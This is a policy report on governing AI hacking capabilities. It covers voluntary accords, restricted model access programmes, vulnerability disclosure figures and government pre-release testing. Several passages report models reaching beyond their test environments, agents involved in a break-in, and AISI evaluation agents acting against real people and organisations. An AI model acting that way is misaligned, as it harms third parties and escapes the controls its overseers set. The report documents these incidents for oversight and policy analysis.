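The Paris summit did not produce a wider agreement on dangerous capabilities. The United States and Britain declined to sign its closing declaration, and Britain complained that the text did not adequately address national security. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, companies made new voluntary commitments, but these concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. AI chief executives joined G7 leaders for lunch in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

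Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach a broader agreement. In November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China belong to the G20, so the compact could reach governments whose developers have signed little or nothing. The disclosure and checking provisions could apply to hacking, but the outline does not limit cyber capabilities.

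### The White House accord

Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, and none is Chinese.

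The two-page text asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to do four things:

- run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- have an internal team check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
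- give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing this work and receiving the auditors' reports.

The first item also says that companies should ensure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This wording fits the accidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed before the accord, in which models reached beyond their test environments. It fits deliberate misuse less well, because a criminal who tells a model to break into a bank intends the result. That case falls mainly under the looser duty to monitor cyber risks. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reads the clause more broadly, as a call for systems that can block models from launching cyberattacks, and adds that leading developers already have such systems but that they sometimes fail.

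None of the four items sets a level of risk at which a company must stop, so the accord is less demanding than clause IV on this point. It is more demanding on outside scrutiny, because the Seoul text lets a company decide whether outsiders play any part. However, an auditor who checks only whether controls operate as intended could pass a company whose controls are too weak.

The board committee addresses a problem OpenAI appears to have had. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had called for faster testing, and it went ahead without adequate security checks. Directors might have intervened if they had heard from the security staff through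 a separate channel and been willing to delay a product.

### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements, and nobody announced a way to enforce it. A signatory that cancels its audits breaks a promise to the president and the public, but the accord doesn't empower regulators to fine it or courts to order the audits.

A broken promise can still have legal consequences by other routes. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought many cases over broken privacy promises. A developer that advertised independent audits but had none could face a similar case, or a suit from investors if it had told them the same thing. Someone harmed by an AI-enabled attack might also cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does. An FTC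 case would depend on the agency's willingness to bring one, and Duball noted that Trump did not include the FTC when he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

Existing computer-crime law gives plaintiffs a more direct claim. In a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of violating California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act and argue that the agents' autonomy is not a sufficient defence. If a court accepts that argument, developers will have a financial reason to prevent such break-ins whether or not they signed a pledge.

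Supporters of the accord value its flexibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves other questions unanswered. The companies agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start".

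This argument has some force because AI changes quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological advances had helped make the recommendations of the House's own AI task force obsolete. The Wassenaar states took four years to amend controls that hindered security researchers, and a mistaken definition of dangerous AI capability could do similar damage. Auditors could also build on the framework for AI safety audits that the startup AIUC released in 2025.

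Critics reply that flexible pledges are no use if companies can ignore them. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) describes the developers as caught in a prisoner's dilemma and points out that nothing in the accord legally compels them to act. Mahmood also objects that the accord does not regulate rogue agents capable of cyberattacks. This objection goes too far, given the clause on unintended hacking, but that clause covers only six companies.

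The critics have the stronger argument on compliance, and the supporters' point about speed does not really answer it. A law could require an independent audit and leave the details to a standard that experts revise every few months. Company law already works roughly this way, requiring audited accounts while separate bodies write and update the accounting rules. However, Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress has not agreed on any.

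### What developers want in law

Some of the companies that signed these pledges have asked governments to go further. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed a national framework based on state safety laws, with a stronger CAISI as the main federal body for frontier AI safety. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, covers hacking and describes a "defender's window", a period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before advanced attack capabilities become widely available.

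OpenAI wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: developers, the services that host and run models, the organisations that offer AI products, and users. Including hosting services matters because many customers use open-weight models through them, and these services can watch for abuse even if the model's developer cannot. The proposal would also give some responsibility to hospitals and small firms that did nothing to create the new capability. OpenAI proposes government help for them, including investment in security and access to advanced AI for defenders.

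Anthropic's proposals give more attention to testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and for a government power to block risky training. That power would let a government act before a dangerous model exists, when there are no weights to steal or publish. It would also require officials to predict hacking skill from incomplete evidence, which OpenAI failed to do accurately even with access to its own finished models. In its policy proposals, Anthropic argues that Congress should not override state laws unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime at least as strong as the measures the company recommends.

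Microsoft signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House accord. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, asks for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. The results would inform decisions about which models may proceed and with what safeguards. The paper also asks for legislation that would authorize governments in advance to impose progressively stronger measures, from extra monitoring to restrictions on computing power. Under these proposals, developers would no longer be the only ones to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is the central judgement in clause IV.

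Several of Microsoft's other proposals concern hacking more directly. Companies that sell frontier-scale computing power or enhanced access to high-risk capabilities would have to identify their customers, find out who ultimately controls the account, and look for signs of misuse. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules to detect money laundering. Developers would have to report defined critical incidents, and companies could share vulnerabilities and near misses through a separate, protected channel. Microsoft also wants vulnerabilities fixed faster, particularly in critical infrastructure and widely used open-source software.

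All three companies have commercial interests in these rules. Microsoft sells security products and computing power, and established developers can afford testing more easily than new competitors can. These interests are a reason to examine details such as which models must undergo tests and who pays. The request can still be sincere, because a developer that wants to hold back a dangerous model also benefits from a rule that holds back its competitors.

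Microsoft asks governments to agree on a common minimum for customer checks across countries, because malicious users would otherwise go to the provider with the weakest checks. A common minimum would still not stop a criminal who runs downloaded model weights on a private server, since no provider is involved to check the customer.

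## Restricted release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber models

Anthropic and OpenAI began checking who could use their best hacking models months before Microsoft asked for a rule. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations it had chosen. OpenAI instead let defenders apply, and let them use more of its models' hacking abilities as they proved more about themselves. By November each company had adopted much of the other's approach.

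### Project Glasswing

Anthropic designed Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It expected other developers to build similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards, and wanted the makers of widely used software to fix flaws in their products first. Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch on 7 April. Nine were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco, Broadcom and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme.

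Partners could use Mythos Preview to search source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing their source code, protect individual devices, and run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks made with the owner's permission. They were to share information and good practice with one another as far as they could. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days and published its first results after 45 days.

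Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for partners to run the model. After the credits were used up, it would charge $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. It also donated $4 million in cash: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, which work on open-source security, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic offered far more in computing than in cash, although the main shortage turned out to be people to check and fix flaws.

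On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join, bringing the total to about 200. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had barely covered, including power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

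Anthropic acknowledged that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so Glasswing reached at most about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic said it had not gone further because neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that a week later Anthropic announced Fable 5, a version of its Mythos-class models for general use. Fable 5 blocked dual-use security work. This let Anthropic release the model's other abilities, but it still had no reliable way to tell a defender's request from an attacker's. Later in June, a US export order suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

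### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's programme was older than Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) launched it as a pilot on 5 February, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. One week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. By May, the programme worked like this:

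1. An applicant proves who they are. Individuals go through an automated identity check, and organisations apply for their teams.
2. OpenAI relaxes the filters on its general model for approved applicants, so that the model refuses fewer legitimate security requests.
3. Applicants who need more give further evidence that they are defenders. If OpenAI accepts it, they can use a model trained to refuse less.
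4. Users secure their accounts. From 1 June, individuals with the most permissive models had to use a login method that a fake website cannot capture. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login system was equally resistant.

An approved organisation could not pass its access on to customers or build it into products for them, according to OpenAI. In May the programme had these levels:

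| Access | What the user could do | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General work, with standard safeguards | Anyone |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Review code, rank reported flaws by urgency, analyse malware, write rules for detecting attacks and check that patches work | Defenders who had passed OpenAI's checks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Also carry out authorised penetration tests and confirm that an exploit works | A smaller group, under stronger verification and account controls |

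At the middle level, OpenAI still blocked requests to steal passwords, hide on a machine, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. At first, GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from GPT-5.5 mainly in which tasks it was allowed to do, but in June OpenAI released a more capable version. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reported that this version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

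Defenders had complained that frontier models refused too many of their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August OpenAI reorganised its access levels into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general model without its outer security filters, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said Blue solved the problem that had kept Hugging Face's staff from using frontier models while they responded to the July break-in.

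OpenAI also published a test of how much each tier unlocks, in which it gave its models sensitive requests such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue members. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95%, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. Blue access therefore adds almost nothing for this kind of work, and nearly all of the protection depends on whom OpenAI admits to Red.

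### Breadth, monitoring and who decides

OpenAI's Trusted Access programme had far more members than Anthropic's Glasswing, but most of them got the general model with looser filters, while every Glasswing partner got Anthropic's strongest hacking model. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber to a smaller group, which is a closer comparison to Glasswing than the full membership.

The two companies also wanted to help different defenders first. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, argued that OpenAI's approach would let more organisations use advanced tools, including local water utilities. A small utility could hardly pass a test based on harm to 100 million people, and it may have no staff who can use a hacking model. But it mostly runs software written by others, and if the software's maker is a Glasswing partner, the utility benefits by installing an update. It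 needs its own access for problems no vendor can fix, such as a badly configured network or control software written for one plant.

Monitoring is easier when the developer keeps a record of what users ask and what the model answers. OpenAI warned that its permissive models might not be fully available under "zero data retention", under which it keeps no such record. It was especially wary of customers who reached its models through another company's platform, because it knew less about who they were and what they were doing. Glasswing partners could also use Mythos Preview through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's current access programme requires data retention by default, but exempts organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models.

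Such exemptions make misuse harder to detect. But a bank has good reason to want one, because a record of its security work could list flaws it has not yet fixed. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would keep a record without putting every customer's flaws in one place.

OpenAI said it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It promised to grant access using clear, objective criteria and to automate more of the decisions. This gives an unknown researcher a better chance than an invitation list does. But OpenAI still writes the criteria and decides who gets the most permissive models, which is why Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as new centres of power in the security industry. Security firms without access now have to compete with firms that have it.

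Anthropic suggested at the launch of Glasswing that an independent body, with members from companies and the public sector, might eventually be the best organization to run such projects. Decisions about who gets access could then depend less on one company's commercial interests. The body would still need the developer's cooperation to monitor and close accounts.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

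By 22 May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

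By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source software projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%.

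The later totals cover flaws of every severity and include those found by other Claude models. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, records Anthropic's count for 22 May. The latest count, for 2 November, is from Anthropic (2026).

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
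| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled in just over five months, but the backlog tripled. Reports rose by 3,491 and known patches by 532, so maintainers received more than six new reports for each flaw they fixed. At that pace of about 23 patches a week, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

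The true patched share is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers don't announce and some reports need no patch. Outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they had reviewed by November, but the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports to maintainers without that outside check, and some of those may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company removed many duplicates from its November totals, which makes the patched share look slightly better than under the old method.

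Outsiders have disputed the figures. About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the dashboard with Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. This suggests that Claude rates far more flaws as severe than maintainers would. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but the comparison uses Anthropic's own records.

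Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. It instead publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the details. But outsiders can't confirm from the hash that a finding is real, so they have to wait for the details.

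A long queue of unfixed flaws limits the benefit of Glasswing because finding a flaw doesn't by itself protect anyone. Somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that no fix exists and write a report. The maintainer then has to write and test a patch, and attackers can use the flaw until users install the patch. Mythos Preview greatly sped up the search for flaws, but much of the remaining work depends on people. In May, Anthropic said a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

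Other people can find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck had earlier described how the security company AISLE found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the flaw. Those discoveries were harmless, but an attacker with a similar model could make them too. A patch can also help attackers for a time, because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack users who have not updated. Defenders therefore benefit from their head start only if they finish repairs before attackers get comparable tools.

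Companies that own their code have moved faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws. OpenAI said in April that its tool, Codex Security, had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. These tools propose fixes to people who can apply them directly, so the numbers are not fairly comparable with those for volunteers handling reports from strangers. Still, the numbers suggest that Glasswing has probably done more for its partners' own products than for open-source software.

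Later models are adding to the workload. The Hacker News (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found over 400 flaws in the kernel of one widely used operating system, each of which could give an intruder wider permissions. Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Bot Mutiny reports that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it was told of the flaws, but few open-source projects have a staff like Mozilla's.

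Both companies have started to fund fixing software flaws as well as finding them. OpenAI helps fund Patch the Planet, which helps open-source maintainers handle flaws found with AI. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source software, but it gives out Claude credits, which cannot be used to pay volunteers. Credits will help if models take over more of the checking and patch writing, but maintainers still have to review code they will be responsible for.

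### The dispute over which countries get access

The week after OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, it demonstrated the model to about 50 US federal cyber defenders in Washington. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reported that OpenAI was also starting to brief members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to get them vetted and signed up. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

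The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over AI safeguards, but the NSA was still testing Mythos Preview.

In May, European finance officials pressed Anthropic to give European organisations access to Mythos, warning that EU companies could fall behind American ones in preparing for AI-enabled attacks. OpenAI was meanwhile bringing GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European defenders, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Opens Cyber Model to EU While Anthropic Keeps Mythos Restricted* (2026). Anthropic's expansion of Project Glasswing in June eased some of the pressure. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a report that NATO and ENISA had received access.

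Later in June, OpenAI listed partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although defenders can get access without a government partnership. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says that middle powers are anxious about their cybersecurity and argues that they are stronger working together. A group of countries might negotiate access that none of them could get alone.

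A country left out of the restricted release still benefits when a Glasswing partner fixes software that the country's hospitals and banks use. But it gets no help with software that only it uses, such as a national tax system. Its organisations may also be slower to install patches, which leaves them exposed once attackers have studied the fix.

Critics of selective access can argue that a private company should not decide which states are protected. Governments are responsible for defending their hospitals and power grids, and a foreign company's choices can make that much harder without the public having any say. OpenAI made a related argument when it launched Daybreak, writing that "frontier defensive capabilities should not be concentrated in the hands of a few." OpenAI also earns money from wider access, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

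The usual reply is that wider access raises the risk of leaks. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access. For example, a government might order a local company to hand over its account. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

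The risk of a leak grows with the number of approved organisations. Suppose each one had a 0.1% chance per year (an invented figure) of letting an outsider use its access, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. A leaked account does less damage than stolen model weights because the developer can close it, but the outsider would keep any exploits already obtained.

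The risk of leaks is a good reason to be careful about direct access but a weaker reason to leave a country's defenders without help, because a developer can share a model's results without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this approach. Customers of Claude Security can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot instruct it to write an exploit. Security companies are building similar products. An attacker could still submit someone else's code and use the list of flaws to plan a break-in.

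Anthropic also worked with the US government on the June expansion, and the two now jointly review applications for Anthropic's highest level of access. This answers the complaint that a company decides alone, but a foreign electric utility may not be reassured that the US government helps decide whether it qualifies.

### Access at the end of 2026

Anthropic replaced its single list of partners with three tiers on 6 October and is moving Glasswing members into the top tier. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

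| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 |

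An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access with a paid account and a passport or other photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team applicants need evidence of professional testing work, background checks and tighter control of their devices and networks, and Anthropic aims to decide on their applications within two weeks. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data at every tier. Companies that want to use the models on behalf of customers need separate approval for each service.

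OpenAI has continued to widen access to its lower tier. By September, 2,000 organisations had signed up to Daybreak, according to Cyber Daily. That month, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for essential services such as water systems, power grids and community banks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants defenders to use within six months. The offer began in the United States, with partner countries to follow. OpenAI also said it would approve every verified US government body, including state, local and tribal ones, for Daybreak Blue at half price.

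OpenAI has been much stricter with its strongest security model. It released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that the model could make attacks much more powerful if misused (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Members of Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026). OpenAI plans to extend access to all Red customers and will retire GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027.

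## Government testing of models before release

OpenAI and Anthropic decide who may use their strongest security models, but governments also want to know what these models can do before they are released. In the United States, CAISI tests models under agreements with five developers, and an executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA a leading role. In Britain, AISI does the testing. Developers in both countries take part voluntarily, and neither government has published a test score that would block a model's release.

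### How an evaluation runs

Developers and the government agree on terms before testing begins. The American government announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, NIST.

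The developer then gives the testers access, often to a version with reduced or no safeguards. When a model refuses a request, testers can't tell whether it could have carried it out, and an attacker with stolen weights or a good jailbreak could get past the refusal. Testers may use the model through the company's own service or run it inside a government network, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments. If the company hosts the model, it may be able to see what the testers are trying, while running it on government computers creates another copy that spies could steal.

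AISI tests models on both short challenges and simulated networks, as it did with Mythos Preview. The short challenges are easier to score, but each covers only one or two skills. The simulated networks test whether a model can sustain an attack. AISI also estimates how long a task would take a human expert, which is more meaningful to a minister than a count of completed steps.

Models don't do the same thing on every attempt, so testers run each test several times, but a few runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Suppose a model's true success rate on some network is 40%. If two laboratories each run the same test ten times, their results will differ by at least 30 percentage points about a quarter of the time by chance. With 100 runs each, a gap that large would almost never occur. Mythos Preview finished AISI's network in 3 of 10 attempts, which showed that it could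 do so but left its success rate very uncertain.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. AISI used to run cyber tests with open internet access and some safety filters off, to match what an attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that on 28 July 2026 its staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. In 10 of 122 runs of one challenge, agents had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained that it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around 1 October. AISI now controls internet access more tightly, watches runs as they happen, and has reconsidered how it designs the tests. These changes make the tests safer, but a model with less internet access may also perform worse than it would if a criminal were using it.

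After the tests, the developer can fix a weak safeguard, limit the release or change nothing. NIST describes the outcome of CAISI's work as "voluntary product improvements". Officials from several agencies also take part in the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and they can use what they learn to protect their own networks before the model comes out.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

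CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and was the obvious agency for this work until June 2026. Access to models varied across agencies. In April, Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the NSA and CAISI could use Mythos Preview but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, could not.

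Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a new system centred on the NSA. It gave the agencies 60 days to create both a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers.

| Body | Its part under the order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps build the tests and the framework; its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" |
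| CISA | Helps build both, and advises the NSA director on which models to cover |
| Treasury | Helps build both |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser | Advise on the design and on which models to cover |
| Commerce Department, through NIST | Advises on the design |

The order doesn't name CAISI, which takes part only through NIST. It also doesn't publicly define a covered frontier model. A model is covered if the NSA director finds that its cyber capability has reached a classified threshold. The government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

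A developer that joins the framework can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, although news reports have often described them as coming before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and software makers on 1 October, the government could have it from 1 September, while the public might wait until December or never get it. The order sets no minimum, so three days of government access would also comply.

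The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that developers can decline to join the program, which is the second half of the scheme, but can't decline the NSA's label. The label carries no penalty under the order, but a developer might find it hard to explain to customers or a court why it had kept a model from the government after the NSA had classed it as dangerous.

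The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials went through the framework on 4 August with a wider group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Companies that were not at the meeting did not get to see it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and a month later, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

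### What the NSA has done with unreleased models

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August, "We want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). He did not say which companies were involved or whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model, and his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

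In December, VandeHei (2026) went further than earlier reporting, writing in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". The article gives no model, date or named source for the last claim. VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not fully explain why the administration kept it quiet.

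Some of the government's actions are public. After the June export order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they returned to the market. Forlini reports that the government also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July, and that Google said it had provided its 3.5 Flash Cyber model to the government before release. "Several" may therefore mean the two Anthropic models and one or two others unknown to the public, or many more. The two Anthropic models fit "pulled back" better than "rejected", since Anthropic had already announced them.

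In July, CNBC had cited two unnamed people who said the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a decision developers had previously made. CNBC also reported that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' AI releases. ChinaTechNews reprinted the CNBC report in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

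The two accounts can both be true, because a developer may follow a request without any formal approval, particularly after the government has shown that it can use export controls against a model. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it was responding to reports that it had asked companies to pause encryption research, so the denial doesn't settle whether it has held up a model.

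The government has examined models before release and has restricted two of them under export law. The claim that it has also rejected finished models after secret tests is plausible, but for now it rests on one article with no named source.

The NSA also has its own interest in these models. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency is experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. That experience makes the agency better able than most to recognise a dangerous hacking model, but it could also have reason to prefer that only a few organisations, including itself, have access to a strong one.

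### Britain's tests depend on goodwill

AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department, founded in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's pre-release evaluations have found dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI has no legal power to make companies share models, and giving it that power would take legislation. Companies have cooperated anyway, partly because AISI's technical staff are good. Its testing software, Inspect, is free to use, and several other national institutes have adopted it.

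In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

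The US administration reversed its position after 17 days. American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without going against the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report. By 1 December, AISI was publishing results on OpenAI's newest models.

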